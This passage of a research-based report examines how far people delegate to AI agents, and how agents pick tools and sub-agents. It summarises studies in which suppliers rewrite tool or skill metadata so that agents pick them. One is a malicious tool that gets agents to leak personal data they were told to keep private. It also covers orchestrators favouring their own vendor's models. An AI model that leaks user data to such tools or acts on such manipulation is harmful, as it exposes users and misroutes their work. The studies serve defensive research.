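Editing seems to explain only a small part of the advisor's poor results, although Zhu and colleagues blame those results on this interference, which they call a "human filter". Accepted trades that began with AI help created nearly the same joint surplus in advisor games ($3.20) as in delegate games ($3.29). Most of the gap between the two kinds of game came from trades that people proposed entirely by hand, which created $2.68 in advisor games and $3.11 in delegate games. Edits to the AI's offers can't directly explain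 that difference, because the proposers of those trades used no AI.

### The case for delegating more

The experiment still suggests an argument that people should hand over more of the decision than they like to. The argument has four premises: the agent bargains better than its user, users who keep the last word lose part of that advantage, delegating would recover the lost gain for the user, and that gain is what the user wants. If all four hold, preferring the advisor is a mistake.

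The agent bargained slightly better than people. In simulation, groups made up only of these agents reached 59.5% of the maximum, against 53.7% for people. Other models have shown no clear lead. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached 62% in a three-colour version of the game, against 59% for people. Users rarely know how good an agent is, and Project Deal showed that a weaker one can cost its user money without any obvious sign.

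The evidence that people discard good advice is stronger, but the time limit made them more likely to do so. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the system took more than ten seconds to respond. Someone using the coach had to draft an offer, wait, read the feedback and redraft, which took 35 to 40 seconds. The delegate required no time for review. A user with a day to consider a removal firm's quote is under much less pressure to ignore advice.

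The evidence that delegating benefits the group is stronger than the evidence that it benefits the person who delegates. An individual's estimated gain from access to the delegate was 2.8% of the group's maximum, which was not significant even before correction. In games with a delegate, players who made all their own offers earned slightly more on average than those who delegated, and players who delegated more often did not earn more. Groups with access to the delegate handed over about half of their proposals and did slightly better than the simulated groups of agents, although that difference could be chance. These results don't suggest that handing over everything would have been best.

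The premise that users want surplus causes the most trouble outside the laboratory. The game assigns everyone's values in advance, and the software copies the user's values into the agent's instructions, including exactly what a blue chip is worth to Ann. Suppose she has grown fond of blue and would actually want $0.60 for each chip. The advisor's eight-for-eight trade, which looked like a gain of $2.40, now costs her 80 cents, and her timid edit to five for five cuts the loss to 50 cents. An observer with only the official values would record the edit as an error.

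Real users are often in Ann's second position. Someone moving house may prefer the firm that moved their sister, or refuse to have strangers in the flat on a Sunday, but not think to mention either until a proposal conflicts with it. When the user edits the proposal, the agent learns something it could not have known. If the agent books without asking, it never learns this, and the user loses the chance to object. The argument for delegating is stronger when users can state completely what they want, such as the cheapest refundable train ticket before noon, than when they discover what they want by looking at the options.

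People also care about who took the action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from a user's own machine. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust was at its lowest (3.10) and the wish to be asked first was at its highest (4.65). Some students regretted the agent's action even when they rated the result a success, because they would not have authorised it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret".

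They suggest that the email worried students because it was irreversible and visible to others, since a check of coursework before submission carried higher stakes and worried them less. The study had only one task of each kind, so it can't separate these causes. In the coursework task, the agent only had to identify the right file and check that nothing was missing, so the students may just have objected to an agent contacting someone in their name. Either explanation is evidence that users want more than surplus.

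Zhu and colleagues concede much of this. They point out that the one-for-one swaps people favour may signal fairness and build relationships, which have no value in a game that ends after nine turns. Players could not talk freely, and they did not know that opponents might be using AI at that moment. If they had been told, they might have become more defensive, and the apparent benefit to people who bargained by hand might have disappeared.

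### A veto window

As a compromise, they propose a delegate with a veto window, level 6 on the scale above. The agent would show the trade and its reasons, then carry it out after a countdown of 5 to 30 seconds unless the user objected. Users would also set limits beforehand, such as a minimum gain, a maximum number of chips per trade and colours the agent must never offer. Ordinary code would check each proposal against these limits, so a language model that misread its instructions could not exceed them.

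The researchers have not tested this design, and they acknowledge that a user who feels obliged to inspect every proposal saves no effort. A more basic problem is that a veto window treats silence as consent, so a user who is asleep or in a meeting has in effect delegated the whole decision. Fifteen seconds may suit a chip game, but a user would need hours to compare removal firms, and a firm might not hold the date that long. The window makes most sense for actions that the agent can delay with little harm and the user can judge quickly.

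### Trust and the wish to check

People's reluctance to delegate comes partly from a lack of trust, but people who trust a system often still want to check it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people in Milan, mostly computer science and engineering students, an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust and said how they would use the system to summarise a similar video. They chose to use it and check the result in 59% of 392 trials, to reject it in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%.

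When a participant's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times higher. But even in the 64 trials with the highest trust rating, participants chose to check the result 37 times and to delegate fully 27 times. They were choosing for a future task and didn't have to do the checking, so the share who would really have checked is probably lower.

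Studies disagree about whether the person or the task has more effect on how much people delegate. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 students 16 small jobs in a website's management system, such as creating posts and deleting users. Two-thirds of the students had an AI assistant that could do the jobs on request. Differences between these students explained about half the variation in how much they used the assistant, and they were no more reluctant to delegate a deletion than a lookup. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study, by contrast, wanted much more control over some tasks than others.

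The difference may come from the stakes, since deleting a made-up user from a practice website harms nobody, while even a mock email to a professor resembles one that could cause real embarrassment. If so, people delegate according to personal habit until an action could have consequences outside the software. Dizon and colleagues also found that assistance reduced clicking and scrolling but did not make people significantly faster, so some may have delegated more for comfort than for speed.

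### What people say they would allow

Surveys cover more people and situations than these experiments, but they ask about choices that respondents may never have faced. The most detailed recent one is an academic study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and an online panel between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want to hand over if an AI system could handle all of it.

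Across all tasks, 16% of answers were "none", 18% "a little", 26% "a moderate amount", 26% "a lot" and 15% "the entire amount". Travel and communication had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest. People were divided on personal finance, where 17% of answers were "the entire amount" and 19% were "none". These figures probably overstate what the general public would accept today, because the sample was familiar with AI and the question assumes that the system can do the job.

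Respondents who wanted at least some help also described how the AI should provide it. In nearly half of the usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task, and in two-thirds they asked it to assist or work alongside them, with many asking for both. For appointments, one respondent wanted the agent to find a time but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour substantial automation while keeping the final say, but only 9% of answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or a similar form of control. An unknown number of others may have taken it for granted.

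None of these questions separates searching for a product from paying for it, but industry surveys do. Two such surveys come from companies that sell fraud prevention services and benefit if banks and shops believe that customers need reassurance. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* describes a survey by Signicat, which also sells digital identity services. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports results from SEON. Some of the Signicat figures below come from IT-Online's *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (2026), which appears to draw on the same survey.

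| Sponsor and sample | Assistance | Spending and signing |
|---|---|---|
| Signicat: 4,050 consumers in nine European markets, August 2026 (Biometric Update, IT-Online) | 65% welcome help such as finding information and completing forms; 44% would let AI compare options | 69% are uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them; 19% would trust it with a small purchase and 8% with a large one; 14% would let it sign an application |
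| SEON: 2,026 US adults, October 2026, weighted to match the population (The Paypers) | 68% use an agent at least weekly for a personal task | 50% are uncomfortable with an agent using their card details to complete a purchase they requested |

Both surveys show a gap between letting an agent help and letting it pay, and two other industry reports point the same way. According to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, covers a report with the headline figure that 74% trust such an agent more than their best friend. Only one in ten would let an agent complete a transaction without their approval, so the trust they reported evidently doesn't extend to letting an agent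 spend their money on its own.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. SEON asked about a purchase the user had requested, while Signicat asked about purchases more broadly, so SEON's question left the agent less to decide. Respondents also seem to disagree about what an agent is. Two-thirds of SEON's American respondents said they used one every week, though many were probably thinking of chatbots. Only 19% of Signicat's European respondents knew of AI that can act on a person's behalf.

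A final approval step would win over some doubters, but perhaps fewer than its supporters hope. In Signicat's survey, 6% would let AI open a savings account from start to finish, and the share comfortable with AI applying for one rose to 20% when it included those who would require final approval. When SEON asked what would increase trust in agents, 50% chose human support when something goes wrong, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes, and 23% said nothing would. For SEON's respondents, being able to get a deposit back and phone someone for help might increase trust as much as another confirmation screen.

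People may also become more willing to delegate with practice. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more of that task, after the researchers accounted for trust and expected savings. Participants in the study by Chiatti and colleagues gradually delegated more over seven videos, and their trust ratings did not fully explain the change. Neither finding shows that experience made people better at judging when to delegate. The first could mean that keen people try AI sooner, and the second could be due to fatigue.

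## How agents choose tools

Even when a user approves every payment, the agent normally chooses its own tools, usually before it has seen any of them work. To get removal prices, the household-move agent reads the supplier's description of each price-comparison tool and calls the one that seems to fit. The supplier's wording therefore strongly affects the choice, as do some factors unrelated to quality, such as a tool's place in the list.

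### From a request to a tool call

The language model inside an agent works from a single text, its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps and the metadata of the available tools. The model continues this text, and it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and filling in its input fields.

A catalogue of thousands of tools is too long to include in full in the model's context, so the software may shorten the list first. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the software retrieves the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request and inserts their metadata into the context, and the model then reasons about them and picks one. The model can't pick a tool that the retrieval step left out.

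Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, write the model's choice as a formula:

t* = argmax S(q, O, P, M(t)), over all tools t in the set T

Here q is the request, O is what the agent has observed so far, P is the developer's instructions and M(t) is the metadata of tool t. The chosen tool t* is the one with the highest score S. The score is implicit, meaning no part of the software calculates it. It is shorthand for how likely the model is to call a tool in that situation.

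The formula has no term for how well a tool works. Two price-comparison tools with the same metadata get the same score even if one holds last year's prices, unless the agent has already used one of them and the result is still in its context. The formula also leaves out the randomness in a model's output and the effect of tool order.

### Measuring bias among equivalent tools

If one tool does the job and the others don't, a strong preference for that tool is simply a correct choice. Bias is easier to see among tools that all do the same job. Blankenstein and colleagues define it as a systematic tendency to favour some tools for reasons unrelated to their relevance or usefulness. They measure it with the total variation distance between the shares of calls that the tools receive (p) and an even split (q):

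TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Suppose a model chooses among five equivalent tools, picking one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An even split would give each tool 20%. The favourite is 40 points above that and the other four are each 10 points below, so TV = ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. This means 40 of every 100 calls would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, the highest possible TV is 0.8, when one tool gets every call.

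The researchers assembled ten groups of five real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The services in each group did the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that all five services could handle, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each model was given every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service appeared once in each position. This let the researchers measure bias towards particular services separately from bias towards particular positions.

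| Model | TV across services | TV across positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Within a group, a model usually showed only one of the two biases. If one service stood out, the model chose it wherever it appeared in the list. Otherwise, the model tended to choose one near the top.

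Blankenstein and colleagues average the service and position columns into an overall score, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.38. They interpret this to mean that roughly 30–40% of choices would have to change for selection to be fair, but the average understates how rigid the models are. A model that always chose the same service would score 0.8 for services and 0 for positions, because the rotation puts that service in every position equally often. A model that always chose the first service listed would score 0 for services and 0.8 for positions. Both would average 0.4, so a model that scores 0.35 is close to following a fixed rule.

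Five of the seven models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3) mostly favoured the same services, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA had less in common with the rest. Agents running on any of the five therefore send most of their traffic to the same few suppliers. If each model favoured different services, the biases would partly cancel out across the market.

GPT-4 and the researchers checked that the services in a group offered the same function, so "equivalent" services could still differ in speed or accuracy. A model could in principle be right to prefer one of them, but it had only the metadata, which gave it little basis for choosing which.

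### What the preferences depend on

To explain the preferences, the researchers compared seven features of the 50 services with how often each model chose them. The best predictor was similarity in meaning between the requests and a service's description. The researchers call it the strongest driver of selection in the abstract, but the correlation was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, a result that could easily be chance. All seven features together explained 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini and less than 40% for every model.

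Direct changes to the metadata had clearer effects. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions of both the services and their input fields, an average of 45% of Gemini's choices shifted. Scrambling only the favourite service's description shifted 42%. Scrambling also made Gemini's and GPT-3.5's choices less even, so both models evidently have preferences that don't depend on the descriptions making sense.

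Some of these preferences may come from training data. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text filled with metadata from one language-detection service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, then barely changed. Exposure in training can therefore create a preference, but the service did not become a favourite, since its share stayed below the 20% it would have received if calls were split evenly. A supplier that people have written about for years may have some advantage that a newcomer can't match by improving its description.

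### Changing one part of the metadata at a time

Real tools differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference affects a model's choice. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, therefore built sets of two, three or five tools that differed in only one part of their metadata: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema (the input fields and how they are organised). The tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order and two jobs on a software-hosting site. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026.

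Their statistical model turns the implicit score into something they can estimate. The probability that a model picks the tool in position i is

P(i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j)

where x_i is 1 if the tool has the feature under study and 0 if it doesn't, β is the effect of that feature and γ_i is the effect of the position. If β is 0, the feature makes no difference. If β is 1, it multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.7.

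The parameter schema had the largest and most consistent effect. Among the clear effects with three tools, the median size was 3.82 for the schema and 1.48 for the server name, which correspond to odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1. Models usually preferred separate fields to a single field containing the same information. Field names also affected their choices. When one email tool named its address field "recipient_id" and its rival used "to", models chose the first tool only 1–10% of the time. When the first tool used "receiver" instead, they chose it 35–51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an identifier, while the request supplies an email address. When they gave both fields the same explanation, the disadvantage disappeared.

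Descriptions that explained the inputs or the results also helped. The effect was clear in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task, and positive in all 21. Tool names rarely mattered.

The schema result seems to contradict *BiasBusters*, where scrambling only the parameters had the smallest effect, but the two studies changed different things. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains each field and kept the field names, while Li and colleagues changed the names and the structure. A model can still work out what a field named "to" is for when the explanation is gibberish. The newer study also used newer models, which might account for some of the difference.

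Some of the preference for certain schemas is sensible. When a request required sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. When that tool's address field was named "recipient_id", three of the models chose it only 53–67% of the time, although it was still the only tool that could do the job. The models had extended reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, so a model that reasons for longer might avoid this mistake.

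Every study that tested a tool's position in the list found that it affects selection, but the direction of the effect varies. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, which offered two tools that were identical except for a name, every model took the first tool at least 92% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took it every time. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports an exploratory test in which the same model took the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. The wording and layout around the list apparently affect which position benefits, so a supplier can't rely on being first, and a developer can't correct for position by assuming that the first tool has the advantage.

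### Praise in descriptions

Wang's main experiments tested how sales language affects tool choice. Each trial gave a model one request and two tools with matching descriptions, then added praise that no one could check to one description, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool". The experiments covered two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance.

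Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. The gains were 35 points for nano and 31 for mini on three types of task that Wang had held back until the analysis was final. A single superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, about as much as a checkable specification such as the resolution of a weather forecast. The results are provisional because two independent raters still have to confirm that the praise contained no factual claims.

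*BiasBusters* had found almost no link between promotional words and selection, with correlations of about 0.1. Wang's evidence is stronger because Wang changed only the praise, while *BiasBusters* compared 50 services that differ in every other respect, which can hide the effect of a few adjectives. An earlier, exploratory experiment with five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also found that sales-heavy descriptions were chosen more often, though those descriptions were longer and included some words about capability. Claude showed the smallest effect.

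Praise is more harmful when it leads an agent to a tool that can't do the job. Neither OpenAI model ever chose a praised tool that lacked the region or language the task needed. But when the praised tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. In the email task, the rate of wrong choices with praise was only 20%, perhaps because a limit of three recipients is easy to compare with a request for 120. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so the difference needs to be tested on new data.

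### Rewriting descriptions to win

Suppliers can go beyond adding a few flattering words and keep rewriting a tool's metadata until agents choose the tool more often. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated this rewriting with a language model in *ToolTweak* and tested it on the groups of services from *BiasBusters*. Mo and colleagues studied an attacker whose tool looks useful but steals data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*. A skill is a packaged capability that a user installs in an agent, and it consists of a description and some code.

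| Study and models | How often agents chose the rewritten tool | With a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sneh and colleagues: six models, including DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 34–82%, up from about 20% | 27–63% after neutral paraphrasing |
| Mo and colleagues: Gemma-3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B, GPT-4o-mini | 81–95% if the attacker knew the agent's field of work; 23–83% if not | 77–94% and 11–61% with a warning in the agent's instructions |
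| Wang and colleagues: eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 64%, up from 15%, if the user also reused a prompt from the attacker; 27% from the description alone | 47–48% behind either of two filters for malicious prompts |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the tasks, the rival tools and the attackers' knowledge all differed. In Sneh and colleagues' study, the supplier could see the competing tools and how often agents chose its own. Mo and colleagues' highest figures depend on the attacker knowing what the agent does. For the skills, most of the increase occurs only if the user copies a prompt that the attacker has published elsewhere, such as in an online prompt market. A skill supplier who controls only the description gains about 12 points.

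The consequences also differ. In *ToolTweak*, a legitimate supplier takes business from equally good rivals, and the user may lose nothing. Mo and colleagues gave each agent made-up personal details and told it not to disclose them. When agents called the malicious tool, they nearly always passed the details on. In the tests where the attacker knew the field, agents still completed at least 86% of their tasks, so a user would usually have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

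Most of the defences were weak. Warnings in the agent's instructions helped when the attacker didn't know the agent's field of work, but cut the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points when the attacker did. Filters for malicious prompts look for commands hidden in a text, but a well-aimed description doesn't need to contain any. The two filters in the skills study also blocked 27% and 38% of ordinary inputs, too many for most products. Human reviewers did no better, and would have blocked 3% of the rewritten material, compared with 91% of material that openly told the agent which skill to choose.

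Neutral paraphrasing works best. A model restates every description in objective language before the agent reads it, which removes much of the advantage that comes from tone. It works less well once suppliers expect it. When the rewriting process was optimised against the paraphrasing, the tools' shares rose again to 34–68%. The abstract of *ToolTweak* also says that perplexity filtering, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, reduces bias. The paper's own results don't support this claim, because the rewritten descriptions read as smoothly as the originals and no perplexity threshold separated them.

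Since an agent can't reliably tell from a description whether a tool is malicious, limiting the data sent to every tool seems a better way to protect personal data. For example, a price-comparison tool needs only two postcodes and a volume. If the agent's software refuses to send anything else, choosing a malicious tool exposes much less data. Mo and colleagues also call for protection when a tool call runs, but they did not test any.

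### Whether a well-described tool is a better tool

Rewarding good descriptions is partly justified, because a tool's description is part of how it works. The model has to fill in the fields correctly, so a clear explanation of each one makes a successful call more likely. Agents therefore have good reason to prefer a clearly described tool, even if the service behind it is no better than its rivals. A supplier might add that a team that documents its tool carefully has probably built it carefully too.

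Wang cites Hasan and colleagues, who examined 856 tools on MCP servers and found at least one quality problem in 97% of the descriptions. Many suppliers could probably get more calls just by describing their tools properly, and agents would benefit too.

A tool's description is much weaker evidence of what happens after a call than of how to make one. If the supplier describes the postcode field wrongly, the call fails and the agent finds out at once. If the supplier claims that the tool covers every removal firm in Leeds when it leaves out half of them, the agent still gets a normal-looking list of prices. Suppliers can exaggerate coverage at almost no risk, so the agent can infer little from such a claim unless somebody has checked it. Careful writing used to be some evidence of a careful supplier because it took effort, but a language model can now produce it for any tool in seconds.

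A checkable specification influenced the models in Wang's experiments no more than a superlative did. In the exploratory tests, adding invented statistics to sales talk did not increase its effect. A supplier that measures its tool's performance and publishes the result therefore gains about as much as one that calls its tool "world-class".

Praise also leaves suppliers worse off as a group. Suppose two equivalent tools each receive 50 of 100 calls. By Wang's estimate, praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with GPT-5.4 nano. If one supplier adds praise, it gets about 96 calls and its rival gets about 4. If the rival does the same, both return to 50 calls but have paid for the copywriting. Each supplier is better off adding praise whatever the other does, unless the copywriting costs more than about nine-tenths of the revenue from its original 50 calls. Once every supplier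 adds praise, agents can't use it to choose between tools.

Accurate descriptions can also be advertising. In the skills study, the researchers added technical details that the skill supported, choosing ones that matched the user's request and that competing descriptions rarely mentioned. A registry that only removed false statements would not have changed the description. A rival skill might well offer the same features without listing them, so an agent should treat a missing detail as a reason to ask or test, where it can, and not as proof that the feature is absent.

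### What a registry could do

A registry, unlike an individual supplier or developer, can change how every tool it lists appears to every agent that uses it. Wang recommends that registries list capabilities and limits in structured fields, hide sales text from the agent while it chooses, and randomise the order of the tools. For tools with numerical limits, structured fields without sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of the improvement came from weakening the effect of praise, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time with ordinary prose without praise. For mini, structured fields alone did not help, but removing the sales text did. Wang has not tested the three changes together in a working registry.

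Milder measures had mixed results in the exploratory study. A "Sponsored" label reduced the sales-heavy tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models and had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3. Telling the agent that some tools came from commercial partners made a clear difference only to Claude. Registry operators don't know which model will read their listings, so removing the praise is safer than relying on the agent to discount it.

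Registries could also convert limits to common units, so that an agent doesn't have to compare megabytes with gigabytes. They could standardise field names as well. Li and colleagues found 169 tools named "send_email" that used 78 different sets of fields, and their experiments suggest that some of those tools lose calls because of trivial differences in naming. But the registry would then have to translate each call back into the supplier's format, and a mistake could break a working tool.

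Blankenstein and colleagues propose a method in which a small model removes the tools that can't handle the request, and the software then picks one of the rest at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the bias towards particular services from 0.34 to 0.11 and towards particular positions from 0.42 to 0.08. In a separate test, 99.6% of the tools the small model kept were suitable, but it dropped 11% of the suitable ones.

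A random choice is fair to suppliers, but it is best for users only if the remaining tools are equally good. If one of five price-comparison tools holds last year's prices, a random choice sends it a fifth of the requests. That is better than favouring the outdated tool because of its description, but worse than avoiding it because its prices are old. To do better, the registry would need to test the tools or collect reliable records of their performance. Structured fields need the same checks, because a supplier can put a false number in a field as easily as in a sentence. Wang notes that registries would have to verify the fields, but did not test how.

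## How agents choose other agents to do part of their work

The household-move agent can also hand part of its task to a subcontractor, such as the route planner. Some developers fix these arrangements in advance. Otherwise, the orchestrator decides during the task whether to delegate a piece of work and to whom.

### Whether to delegate, and to whom

Delegating is worthwhile when the subcontractor's work is enough better or cheaper than the orchestrator's own to justify the effort of briefing the subcontractor and checking the result. The brief matters because it is often the only information the subcontractor has about the task. For a small job, the orchestrator may be better off doing the work itself, even when the subcontractor is more skilled.

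Using extra models can also make the result worse. In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*, Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) studied HuggingGPT, a framework in which a language model assigns requests to specialised models. When asked to find objects in a picture, the language model nearly always used both an object detector and a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy was 20% with both models and 68% with the detector alone, which also used half the energy. However, the detector worked alone in only 0.7% of 5,000 requests, and those may have been easier. Smirnova and colleagues suspect that the language model lost information when it merged the two outputs into one answer.

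An orchestrator choosing an agent for a task may have only the candidates' names. It then relies on what it learned about them in training, which may be nothing if they are newer than its training data. In other cases, it also has descriptions that the candidates or their vendors wrote, such as agent cards. The most useful information is a measured record, such as "passed 41 of 52 tasks of this kind".

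### DecisionBench

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each kind of information helps. It used 11 models from seven vendors, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model served as orchestrator in turn and could call the other ten, up to ten times per task. A called model saw only its brief and its own standing instructions.

The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: 133 research questions from GAIA, 132 customer-service conversations from τ-bench and 160 function-calling tasks from BFCL. Every model attempted all 425 tasks under five information conditions, for a total of 23,375 task instances.

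Before the main experiment, each model worked alone on a separate set of tasks. A program labelled each step with one of seven skills, such as numerical computation or information retrieval, and calculated each model's pass rate on each skill. The researchers used these rates to decide which peer was best suited to each piece of delegated work.

| What the orchestrator could see | Delegations analysed | Share that went to the best-suited peer |
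|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Vendors' claims and public test results, loaded in advance | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured records, loaded in advance | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two outside models that had read each peer's earlier work, loaded in advance | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured records, available on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Vendors' claims and public test results left orchestrators no better at finding the best of ten peers than random guessing, which would succeed 10% of the time. Measured records helped, especially when the orchestrator had to request them. In the three conditions with information loaded in advance, orchestrators had a summary in their instructions and could request a fuller version.

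The results from Gao and colleagues don't support their conclusion that how the information arrives matters more than its content. Providing the measured records on request instead of loading them in advance raised the share by about 9 points, and a simple comparison of the two shares gives about a 6% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. With the loading method held constant, switching from public claims to measured records raised the share by 13 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison with names only also doesn't isolate the effect of the information, because orchestrators in the other four conditions received extra advice on when to delegate.

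The measured records contained the same pass rates that determined which peer was best, so an orchestrator with those records could look up the answer. It still picked the top peer less than a third of the time. Some of these misses may have been sensible, because orchestrators were told that cost matters, but choosing a second-best peer at a tenth of the price counted as wrong. Some pass rates also came from very few cases, such as 9 passes out of 11 for Claude Opus 4.7 on following company policy, so a peer may have ranked first by luck.

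The percentages cover 1,171 delegations, but the paper's average rates imply about 3,300 in total. The labelling program probably could not assign a skill to the rest.

### Why better choices barely changed the results

Better selection hardly affected how many tasks the orchestrators completed. On GAIA, the average success rate was 40.7% when orchestrators saw only names and 40.8% when they could request records. Across all three benchmarks, none of the four kinds of information changed the success rate by more than about one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

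The main reason is that orchestrators seldom delegated. When given only the names of other agents, they delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA and 0.17 times on BFCL. On τ-bench, they delegated 89 times in 7,260 attempts across all conditions. If one task in five involved a delegation, orchestrators with better information sent an extra 15 of every 100 delegations to the best peer, and that peer raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, the overall success rate would rise by 0.2 × 0.15 × 30, or 0.9 points. The experiment's margin of error was about 1.5 points in either direction, so it would probably have missed an improvement of that size.

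An unchanged success rate doesn't show that an orchestrator chooses well. A developer who looks only at finished tasks can't distinguish an orchestrator that finds the right specialist from one that rarely delegates and picks agents at random when it does. Bad choices can also raise costs rather than lower the success rate if the orchestrator notices poor work and redoes it.

An average can also hide opposite changes in different models. On GAIA, providing records on request raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 41% to 57%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower with every kind of information than with names alone. The researchers ran each combination only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

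Gao and colleagues also estimated how much orchestrators could gain from perfect delegation. They assumed that an orchestrator hands the whole task to the peer with the best record on the main skill involved, and that the peer succeeds as often as its record predicts. The average success rate would then rise by 15 points on τ-bench, 27 on GAIA and 31 on BFCL.

These estimates are optimistic, since the peer with the best record may partly have been lucky. Much of the gain also comes from weak models handing entire tasks to strong ones. MiniMax M2.5, for example, would go from 17% to 80% on GAIA. A user could get most of that improvement by starting with a better agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 93% on GAIA with names only, well above the 67.5% the researchers estimate for the average orchestrator with perfect delegation. Splitting a task among several specialists might gain more than handing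 it all to one, but the researchers did not estimate that.

Records may be more useful when they also tell the orchestrator which work to hand over. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, paired a strong lead model with one cheaper worker, so the lead only had to decide whether to delegate. They first had both models do the same tasks alone and measured cost and quality for each kind of subtask. Their rule gives each subtask a score:

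D = δ · saving − (1 − δ) · risk

The saving is the share of the lead's cost that using the worker would avoid. The risk combines the average and the worst loss of quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user sets δ, and a higher value gives more weight to saving money. Under its instructions, the lead should delegate if D is at least 0.15, keep the work if D is −0.15 or less, and otherwise use its own judgement.

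When building web applications, for example, the worker saved 77% on server-side logic, with a risk of 0.34. The lead should keep this work at δ = 0.10 (D = −0.23), decide for itself at δ = 0.40 (D = 0.10), and delegate at δ = 0.75 (D = 0.49).

On ten applications, the lead agent working alone scored 70.2 out of 100 at a cost of $0.83 per application. When it could delegate but had no records, it scored 75.6 at $0.59. With records and δ = 0.75, it scored 78.5 at $0.67. On a set of command-line tasks with a different pair of models, records raised the pass rate from 54% to 61%.

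This is weak evidence that the records themselves helped. Passes on the command-line tasks rose from 25 to 28 in 46 runs, but the lead passed 27 when it had only a list of typical subtasks and no worker. At the two lower settings of δ, the lead scored worse on web applications than when it delegated without records. Still, Arya and Jain found some improvement in a setting where the lead delegated often, which fits the explanation that results in DecisionBench were flat because delegation was rare.

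### Self-preference

Orchestrators may also favour models from their own vendor. Gao and colleagues measure this self-preference by dividing the actual share of delegations that go to the same vendor by the share that chance would predict:

self-preference ratio = actual same-vendor share ÷ (k − 1)/(N − 1)

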